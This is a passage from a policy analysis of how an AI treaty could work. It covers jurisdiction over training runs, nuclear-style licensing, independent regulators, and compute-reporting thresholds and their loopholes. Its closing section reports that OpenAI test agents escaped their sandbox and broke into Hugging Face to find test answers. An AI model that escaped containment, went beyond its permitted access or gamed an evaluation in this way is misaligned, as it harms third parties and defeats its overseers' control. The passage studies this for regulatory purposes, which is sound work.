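For AI, this difference would encourage jurisdiction shopping. Suppose an AI statute followed the British model, and a developer moved its registration from London to a country outside the treaty before starting a training run on chips abroad. The statute would no longer apply to the company's conduct abroad. It would still apply to any British citizens who took part, but prosecutors would have to prove what each of them did and knew. The company could pay those employees' legal fees, hire others to replace them and keep the model.

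A treaty could close most of this gap by requiring each state to cover companies that are headquartered there or controlled by its nationals, as well as those incorporated there. American sanctions law provides a precedent, since it has barred foreign companies that Americans own or control from most business with Iran since 2012. Other governments dislike such rules. An EU regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, so obeying one law can mean breaking the other. Accepting more tests of nationality would also lead two states to claim the same company more often.

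A narrower option is to regulate relocation. A developer would have to notify the national authority before moving its registration, model weights or key staff abroad, and would remain liable for anything it did before leaving.

Rules based on individual nationality have a different weakness, which is that an employer can get around them by giving the work to people they don't cover. In October 2022 the United States barred "US persons" from supporting the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese plants without a licence. The Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The rule took effect within days, but only on Americans.

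### One training run in four countries

Suppose a company is registered in country A, where it has a postal address but no staff. Two executives, who are citizens of B but live in D, approve a training run without the permission that an AI treaty requires. The chips are in C, and the engineers, who are citizens of D, log in from home. All four countries are parties to the treaty, and their statutes copy the three clauses of Article VII, with "unauthorized training run" in place of chemical weapons.

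C is best placed to stop the run. It has territorial jurisdiction over the data centre, so it can order the compute operator to shut down the chips and hand over the logs. It could probably also charge the people in D, since a state may generally punish an offence committed partly in its territory. The statute should remove any doubt by providing that a run takes place both where the chips are and where people direct it.

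D has territorial jurisdiction over the executives and the engineers, and its police can arrest them. A prosecution could still fail if D's statute only forbids operating a cluster within its borders. The OPCW's model legislation for chemical weapons also makes it an offence to assist or encourage someone else's prohibited activity. A similar clause would cover an engineer in D who logs in to a cluster abroad.

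B has nationality jurisdiction over the two executives, and clause 1(c) requires it to have a law that applies to them. B can't arrest them unless D extradites them or they travel to B.

A's position is the least clear. Clause 1(c) leaves companies out. Clause 1(a) arguably applies because a registered office places the company on A's territory, but the company did nothing there. If A's own statute goes further, as Britain's does for chemical weapons, A can impose a strong sanction by fining the company or striking it off the register.

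Clause 1(b), which covers places under a state's control, would matter only in an unusual case, such as if the data centre were on a military base that B operated in C. B would then have to prevent the run. Article VII doesn't deal with control of a company. If B's statute covered foreign companies controlled by its citizens, B could fine the company as well as prosecute the executives.

The company could reduce these risks step by step. If it moved its registration to a country outside the treaty, A would lose its claim, but B, C and D would keep theirs. If it then rented chips in a country outside the treaty, C would lose its claim too. If the executives and engineers also moved to such a country, D would have only a nationality claim against the engineers who were its citizens. If the company replaced those engineers with people from countries outside the treaty, only B would still have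 a case, against two individuals it couldn't arrest.

When several states can claim jurisdiction, Article VII doesn't rank them. The OPCW's 1998 note lists the states that may become involved, including the state where the offence took place, the state holding the accused and the accused's state of nationality. Any party can ask another to prosecute, and the other must respond. States have no general duty to extradite, but a state that refuses should put the accused on trial itself.

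Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, a condition called double criminality. Suppose C's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, B's is 10^26, and the run used 5 × 10^25. If the executives fly home to B, C can't get them back, because they have done nothing illegal under B's law. A common minimum threshold would solve this only for runs above the minimum. Very different penalties can also obstruct cooperation, for example if C imposes ten years in prison and B only a fine.

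Regulators would have more trouble than prosecutors in getting evidence from abroad. Many AI duties would probably carry administrative fines, and legal assistance is less developed in administrative matters, according to the OPCW's note. The Hague conventions on serving documents and taking evidence abroad don't cover administrative matters, so C's regulator couldn't use them to obtain the company's records from A. The treaty would need to let national authorities request evidence from each other directly. For chemical weapons, Switzerland and to a limited extent the United Kingdom wrote cooperation with foreign courts into their statutes, and the OPCW suggested a protocol listing the forms of assistance states must give each other.

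The same people could also face punishment twice. A state should check for double jeopardy before it extradites anyone, but the main UN human rights treaty prohibits a second trial only within the same country, so an acquittal in D wouldn't prevent a trial in C. Within the EU, a final judgment in one member state generally bars prosecution for the same acts in the others.

An AI treaty could adopt the EU rule, with an exception for sham trials so that a friendly government couldn't protect a developer by acquitting it. C could still stop the run at once while the four governments agreed on who should prosecute, most likely D because the suspects live there. Each state could deduct from its fine on the company what another had already collected. If D had fined it $50 million and C's law called for $80 million, C would collect the remaining $30 million.

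## The Convention on Nuclear Safety: licensing and an independent regulator

Nearly every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has named a national authority, but that treaty has almost no rules about the authority's powers, budget or independence. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994, in force since 1996) has such rules. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land, most of which belong to utilities rather than ministries. An AI treaty would need similar rules if national agencies had to decide whether to give companies permission, since a weak agency could approve everything.

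### What national law must contain

Article 7 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires national law to provide for safety requirements, licensing, inspection and enforcement. The law must prohibit operating a plant without a licence and allow licences to be suspended, modified or revoked. The Convention defines a licence as any authorization that makes the applicant responsible for siting, designing, building, commissioning, operating or decommissioning a plant. A utility with permission to build a reactor may therefore still need permission to start it. Under Article 9, the licence holder keeps the main responsibility for safety even after the regulator's approval.

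Article 8 requires states to give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. They must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's work and that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The Convention doesn't define "adequate" or "effective", so each country decides for itself how many inspectors are enough, whether it has one reactor or more than fifty.

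Before each review meeting, normally every three years, each party reports on what it has done to implement the Convention, and the other parties question it (IAEA, 2024). The Convention sets no fines and gives nobody the power to close a plant or replace a regulator.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan was a party to the Convention from the start. From 2001 its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan could argue that NISA was a distinct body and that a separate commission in the Cabinet Office checked its work. An IAEA review mission in 2007 accepted that NISA was effectively independent, but suggested that the law should reflect this more clearly. It also asked Japan to clarify how NISA and the commission divided their roles. NISA was still part of the ministry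 when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, more than twice the height the plant was designed for. It gave NISA the result four days before the disaster. NISA had told utilities in 2006 to recheck their plants against earthquakes and tsunamis, but had let them delay the work. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the accident was "man-made" and that the regulators had come to serve the industry. A more independent regulator would have had less reason to wait, though it might still have failed to get a higher sea wall built in time because experts disagreed about the tsunami risk.

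Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the Environment Ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with parliament's consent, and the founding law restricts staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority refused a reactor restart for the first time under the post-Fukushima rules, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under Tsuruga 2.

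International review found the weak point four years before the accident. But Japan faced no consequence for leaving the law as it was, and could claim to comply because Article 8 is vaguely worded. The parties haven't tightened that wording since. In 2015 they rejected a Swiss proposal to amend the Convention's rules on plant design and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

The EU went further with a 2014 directive on nuclear safety. It requires that regulators have their own budget allocation, take no instructions from bodies that promote nuclear energy, and be free to publish safety information without anyone's clearance. The European Commission can take a member state to court for not complying. An AI treaty would probably need both specific requirements and a way to enforce them, since a court or treaty body can't enforce a word like "adequate" without knowing what to measure.

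### The dispute over the American regulator

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation long before the Convention. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over regulation. The NRC's five commissioners serve fixed terms, and under the statute the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

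In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit significant rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another order gave the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, a larger role in authorizing test reactors. In June Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of the reasons for removal listed in the statute.

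The administration argues that the NRC had become an obstacle. According to the May order, only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The administration also argues that a president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise executive power, since voters can hold only the president to account. Critics reply that commissioners whom the president can dismiss at any time may find it hard to refuse a licence when the president wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050.

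Article 8 doesn't settle this, because the NRC is still legally separate from the Department of Energy and the Convention has no rule on dismissing commissioners. If an AI treaty limited the grounds for removing a regulator, other parties could at least complain of a definite breach when a government removed one on other grounds. The treaty couldn't restore the official to office if American courts held that the Constitution gave the president the power to dismiss them.

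### What an AI licence could attach to

A nuclear plant needs permission at several stages, and an AI statute could also license more than one thing.

A licence for the developer would work like a banking licence. The national authority would examine the company's security, management and testing staff, and repeat the examination every few years. A company that releases many models wouldn't need separate permission for each. But the authority would learn little about OpenAI's next model from licensing the company. Revoking the licence would also shut down every product at once, and a regulator might never be willing to do that once hospitals and banks depended on those products.

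Licensing the training run lets the authority decide before a dangerous model exists. It would also cover models that a company never sells. The usual trigger would be a compute threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that computation is measurable, known before training, and tied to expensive hardware. However, further training below the threshold can still change what a model can do. The authority would also have to decide without a model to test. It could partly address this by licensing a run in stages, for example by requiring tests after a quarter of the planned computation.

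Under a release licence, the authority could test the finished model, but by then the company might already be using it internally, or someone might have stolen it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test environment, so a rule limited to public release might not have covered them. Revoking the licence also does nothing about open-weight copies people have already downloaded.

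In the United States, a company could argue that software or its output is speech and that a release licence is censorship in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision, quick access to a court, and proof from the government that it was right to refuse. If the same rule applied to AI, an authority could not leave an application undecided for a year.

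The data centre is physically the most like a nuclear plant, because it is large, stays in one place, and can be switched off if an inspector orders it. But licensing data centres would also burden clusters used only for weather forecasting, and a developer could still rent chips abroad.

The draft Great American AI Act in the United States would also have a federal centre license private organizations to audit frontier models, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. A developer would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. This needs fewer government experts, but the authority would have to make sure that auditors are not lenient with the companies paying them.

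Of these options, licences for the training run and for release work best together, because the training licence covers models that are only used internally and the release licence allows tests of the finished product. Data-centre licences would then mainly help the authority catch unlicensed runs. This is an inference from the nuclear model, and no country licenses frontier AI this way.

### The American practice of 2026

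The United States has no licensing statute for AI, but in 2026 its government began to decide when some models could reach the public. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to give the government 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The government uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models are covered. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

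Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model and the more restricted Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and reportedly gave the company as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

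Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. It says that after the June order, other companies could hardly treat a request as voluntary. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published the same argument in *What Should Be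 Done* (2026).

The administration can point out that its order makes participation voluntary for companies. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A licensing law for frontier AI would normally have to deal with them. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the president a temporary power of this kind, subject to court review.

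American practice has something like the revocation in Article 7 but lacks most of the steps that should precede it. Developers have no public safety requirements from which to learn what would make a model unacceptable. The administration finished its framework in early August but kept it secret, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers.

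The legal basis is doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department told one company in a confidential letter that it now needs an export licence. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, because a user who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or source code. The department would probably reply that foreign companies can train their own models on large numbers of such answers.

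Just Security had predicted that courts would immediately block a permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute. In June, however, Anthropic complied the same evening, and private negotiation ended the matter. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer a quick deal to a lawsuit, so the lack of legal authority limits the government less than it seems to.

The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria and a right of appeal. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after thirty days unless new evidence justified renewing it. A treaty's implementing law could adopt most of these terms, but thirty days may not be long enough to make a training run safe.

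### How independent are the present AI regulators?

A frontier AI treaty could replace the terms "adequate" and "effective" with facts that each state must report. Four such facts are easy to check: who can appoint and remove the regulator's head, where the regulator's money comes from, how many technical staff it has, and whether it can stop a training run.

| Test | EU AI Office | National authorities under the EU AI Act | US centre for AI standards |
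|---|---|---|---|
| Head | The Commission appoints and can reassign | Each member state decides | No statutory protection |
| Money | EU budget, through the Commission | National budgets | $10 million a year from Congress, plus a loan |
| Staff | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in compliance | The Act sets no minimum | Less than a third of the British institute's |
| Power to stop | Can take a model off the EU market; no express power over training | Can withdraw high-risk systems; the AI Office handles general-purpose models | None |

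The AI Office is strongest on powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal information requests three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

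But the Office has few staff for its task. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the source of the figures in the table, reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people between them. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. However, the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit has a technical background (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

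The AI Office would have more trouble passing a test of separation. It belongs to the Commission, which wants to build a European AI industry, and it runs programmes that support AI research and adoption. Its position resembles NISA's inside the Japanese ministry. The Commission also has to weigh its relations with Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". No evidence shows that this pressure has changed a decision on AI, but an agency outside the Commission would be less exposed to it.

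The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and have adequate resources, and member states must report on those resources every two years. Member states were due to notify the Commission of their single contact point by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites.

The American centre is the weakest of the three. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration renamed it in autumn 2026. In April that year the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor lasted a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November officials had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US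 center for AI safety* (2026)). Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money.

Transformer reported that in June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. A US senator raised the reports with two White House officials in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026). The EU's nuclear regulators have a right to publish to prevent this kind of restriction. Without that right, if a regulator's tests found a dangerous model and the government preferred to keep quiet, neither the public nor other parties to a treaty would learn of it.

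The think tank IFP estimates that the centre has about $15 million in funding for 2026, including its share of the loan, and needs $84 million a year for the tasks the administration has given it. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. The British AI Security Institute has almost six times the centre's funding but, like the centre, can't order a developer to stop.

In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). That would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. According to Transformer, the bill would raise the centre's funding to only $20 million and order a study of whether the centre should have more authority, so a developer could still ignore its findings.

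## The American compute-reporting rule of 2023–2025

A regulator can only license or stop a training run that it knows about. The United States began building a system to find out about training runs under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the regulations meant to make the system permanent.

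### What companies would have reported

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), put separate duties on developers and compute operators. A developer had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The report covered current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how the company protected the training and the weights. It also covered the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. These included tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, exploit software flaws or copy itself.

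The owner of a large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The reporting threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic.

The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey of developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), under which American companies would have notified it every quarter of runs and clusters above the limits. Each notice would have covered the next six months, so a developer planning a run for August would have emailed the department by 15 April. The department would then have sent detailed questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer them. A company with no further activity would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

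The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to require a combined 5,000 hours of work from them a year. The rule's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information on industries that support national defence. The proposal gave the department no power to refuse or delay a training run.

A separate proposal dealt with foreign developers that rent American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. A provider would also have had 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. Its report would have given:

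- the customer's name, address, ultimate owner and means of payment
- the internet addresses used to manage the account
- the estimated number of operations and the start and end dates
- the type of chip
- the security of the weights, including any thefts in the past four years

Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to file the same report with their provider, which would have passed it on. Providers would have had to cut off resellers that kept failing to comply. Fines could have reached $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the deal, whichever was higher, and individuals who wilfully broke the rules could have gone to prison for up to 20 years.

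Few critics objected to the rule's aim. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supported it but argued that the proposed checks would be ineffective. The software industry group BSA wanted reports only on customers using a very large, defined amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but advised the department to delay the training reports until allies had similar rules, warning that developers would otherwise have a reason to move to foreign cloud providers. That risk is the best argument for putting the reporting duty in a treaty.

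### What exists now

No federal law requires American companies to report training runs or clusters as such. The 2026 order on early access to new models is voluntary and doesn't replace the reports. Under a Commerce Department policy described in Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, an exporter may need a licence if it knows that someone will use its chips to train AI models. This gives sellers a reason to ask how buyers will use the chips, but it doesn't create a register of training runs.

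The identity checks have a firmer basis than the rest because they rely on an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. Revoking Biden's order left that one in place. In March 2025, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the checks as a proposal.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer knows that it will. This is the closest rule in force to the American developer report. The EU has no equivalent requirement for compute operators.

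The American system was easy to abolish because it depended on an executive order and two unfinished rules rather than a statute, which only Congress could have repealed.

### Why developers and operators should both report

If only the developer reports, the authority has to take its word for the size of a run. A cloud provider has its own record, because it bills customers for the chips they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these billing records as usable now, since providers already log chip type, hours, power and network traffic.

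The chip-hours on those bills set an upper limit on how much compute a training run could have used. Real runs achieve perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of that limit, so a developer who reported less than 20 per cent would have to explain why.

The American proposals would seldom have required both the developer and the cloud provider to report the same training run. If an American developer rented chips, it would have reported the run, but its cloud provider would have reported only that the cluster existed. If a foreign developer rented the same chips, the provider would have reported the run, but the developer usually wouldn't have had to. An implementing law should require both reports for domestic and foreign developers alike, so that the two can be compared.

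Even two reports are of limited use when one company is both developer and operator, as Google is when it trains on its own chips. The authority would then need records from someone else, such as the chip supplier or the electricity company. Power use can reveal a large computing job, but Ansari points out that it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation without other evidence.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered developers, compute providers and auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Cluster operators would have had to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' computing. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, so they do not create a second record from operators. CSIS observes that the bills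 that became law were more modest and close to what companies already did.

### Thresholds from 10^22 to 10^26

The thresholds in current law and in the main proposals differ by a factor of 10,000.

| Training computation | Law or proposal | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Report and prior approval | Draft treaty |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models | Draft treaty |
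| 10^23, biological data | Executive Order 14110 | Developer reports | Revoked |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues; Miotti | Ban | Draft treaties |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, which brings testing, incident and security duties | In force |
| 10^25 | ControlAI | Training licence | Proposal |
| 3 × 10^25, fine-tuning | California SB 1047 | Safety duties, if the work cost over $10 million | Vetoed |
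| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110 | Developer reports | Revoked |
| 10^26 | California SB 1047 | Safety duties, if training cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Transparency and incident duties | In force |
| About 10^26 | Belfield | Notice, later approval | Proposal |

A run of 5 × 10^25 would be illegal under both draft treaties, regulated in the EU and below California's threshold.

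A threshold for runs also has to fit the size of cluster that the law leaves unwatched. The MIRI draft's limit is 16 H100s. In FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Sixteen of them at half utilization perform:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

Dividing 10^22 by this rate gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years, which is too slow to be practical. With 16-bit arithmetic, both times would double.

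The American limits were less well matched. At half utilization, a cluster just under the limit of 10^20 operations per second could complete a reportable run of 10^26 operations in 23 days, and a cluster half that size could do so in 46 days. Neither cluster's owner would have had to declare it. To make such a run take two years on an undeclared cluster, the department would have had to lower the cluster limit about thirtyfold, to roughly 3,000 H100s. That would have brought in many more operators than the 15 companies it expected.

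### One run in three countries

National thresholds are also easy to avoid if each country counts only the computation on its own territory. A developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among data centres in three countries. The sites could train together and exchange updates, or each could do a third of the work and send the partly trained model to the next. Each country would count only 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26, so none would receive a report.

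The clusters could also go unreported. If each site had 33,000 chips running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the three sites working at once would finish in about 35 days. Each site would have a third of the capacity that triggered the American duty to report a cluster.

The law should therefore count all computation that goes into a model, wherever it takes place, and require the developer to declare the total and list the sites. The Commerce proposal would have caught the simplest version of this scheme, because it applied to any training run by an American company and contained no condition on where the chips were.

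Operators need a lower threshold than developers because each sees only part of the run. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. With a warning at a quarter of 10^26, all three operators in the example would report. If they gave the same reference number for the run, the treaty body could add up their figures and compare the total with the developer's.

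A developer could respond by using five countries, with 2.4 × 10^25 operations in each, and stay just below the warning level. Lowering that level would catch the five-way split too, but would flag more ordinary customers. National laws therefore have to rely mainly on the developer's duty to declare the total, with a heavy penalty for a false figure.

### Definitions that must match

Adding up reports from several countries works only if everyone counts in the same way.

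The Commerce proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning (further training to improve or adapt a model). It didn't specify whether successive stages counted as one run. A developer might have trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 4 × 10^25 and argued that neither stage passed the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 avoids this by adding the computation used for later fine-tuning and other material changes to that used for the original training, and the AI Act counts "cumulative" computation. A treaty should also count the total computation used to train each model.

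**Fine-tuning.** *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training computation. The paper found no statistically significant gain in performance below about that level. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, 1.2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning (13 per cent) would not count, while 1.5 × 10^25 (17 per cent) would count and take the model over the 10^26 threshold. This cutoff spares companies that make small adjustments, but it is more complicated than counting all fine-tuning, and a model could end up nearly 15 per cent above the threshold without a report.

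The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a different fraction for a related question. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Two states that chose different fractions could disagree about whether a company fine-tuning an open-weight model had to report.

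**Distillation.** A developer can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which takes less computation than starting from nothing. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar methods reduce the computation needed by up to about tenfold, and they want regulators to adjust for it. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^25 operations would then count as up to 2 × 10^26. They also propose an adjustment for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. This saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the computation. At the upper end, 2.4 × 10^25 operations could produce a model that would otherwise take 10^26.

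These adjustments would be hard to put in a statute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure the savings. A company could also reasonably object to a legal duty based on the top of a range of estimates. A safer rule would require developers to declare any model they learned from or built on, and let the authority decide whether to investigate.

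Developers also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data. If a law counts only the computation used in training itself, a company can use large amounts of computation to produce better data and leave it out of the report. The Commission's guidelines include the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic data for training. A country adopting the same rule would need to specify how it applies when a developer buys the data from another company, which may not know or disclose how much computation it used.

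The Commerce proposal counted a step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would report 6 × 10^25 for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 and appear well below the threshold. The proposal included integer as well as floating-point operations, but set no standard number format for measuring a cluster's speed. Since H100s are twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit formats, a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second could have about 100,000 chips or about 50,000, depending on the format used. Scher and colleagues' rule of taking the higher count is stricter and would work for both runs and clusters.

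**Affiliates.** The proposal covered an American company's foreign branches. But *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*, an analysis by the law firm Winston & Strawn, notes that the proposal didn't mention subsidiaries. Unlike a branch, a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent company. The developer in the three-country example could have set up a subsidiary in each country and had each one carry out a third of the run. Adding together all computation by companies under common control would close this gap. The total would also need to include any other companies that have agreed to train the same model, because independent companies could otherwise divide a run by contract.

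### Checking the figures

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures for computation. None had an independent technical way to check that a figure was correct or that a company had disclosed every relevant run.

Ansari also argues that the American order showed that reporting by cloud providers was feasible. The evidence is thin, because the cloud rule never took effect. The department's more modest achievement was to survey developers within three months of the order.

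Some technical checks already work when everyone cooperates. Software that looks at power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognized AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Researchers haven't systematically tested the software on developers who disguise their work. H100 chips contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone with access to the chip's internal software could interfere with them. A tamper-resistant meter would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

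For the next few years, national authorities would have to rely on comparing records, auditing companies and visiting sites. These methods don't find an operator that never registers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that five of eight treaty proposals included reports on the use of computing power, but only two included customer checks by compute providers. It concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, but smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. A country that doesn't know who owns its chips may therefore be unable to enforce a low threshold.

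### Is computation a good measure of risk?

Newsom gave the main objection when he vetoed SB 1047, asking whether the law should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of [cost and computation]". A small model built to design pathogens may be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements. Scher and colleagues would also prefer limits based on capability, but they argue that no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they use computation as a proxy.

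Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability, because a developer can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computation each time it runs. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per run can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting the computation used to run a model too. That would be difficult in a report due before training, because the developer may not yet know how customers will run the model.

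Thresholds can also become too broad. According to Ansari, the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, a sixteenfold increase in two years. A threshold chosen to cover a handful of companies could soon apply to many that are far from the frontier, even while better algorithms let some dangerous models stay below it. Raising the threshold would help those companies but leave even more of the dangerous models below it.

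These objections are stronger against a ban or a licence than against a duty to report, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to fill in a form, whereas a ban would stop the project. For models below the threshold, the authority needs a separate power to impose duties. In the EU, the Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk. To use this power, it first has to learn that the model is dangerous, which it can't do from a report on computation.

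## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: who must be told of an AI incident, and when

Regulators can also learn that a model is dangerous from incidents involving it, whatever the size of its training run. Laws on frontier AI therefore require developers to report certain incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and California officials concluded that their state's law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in.

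### What happened and who found out

The agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction, were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to keep them off the internet. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly responsible ran a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

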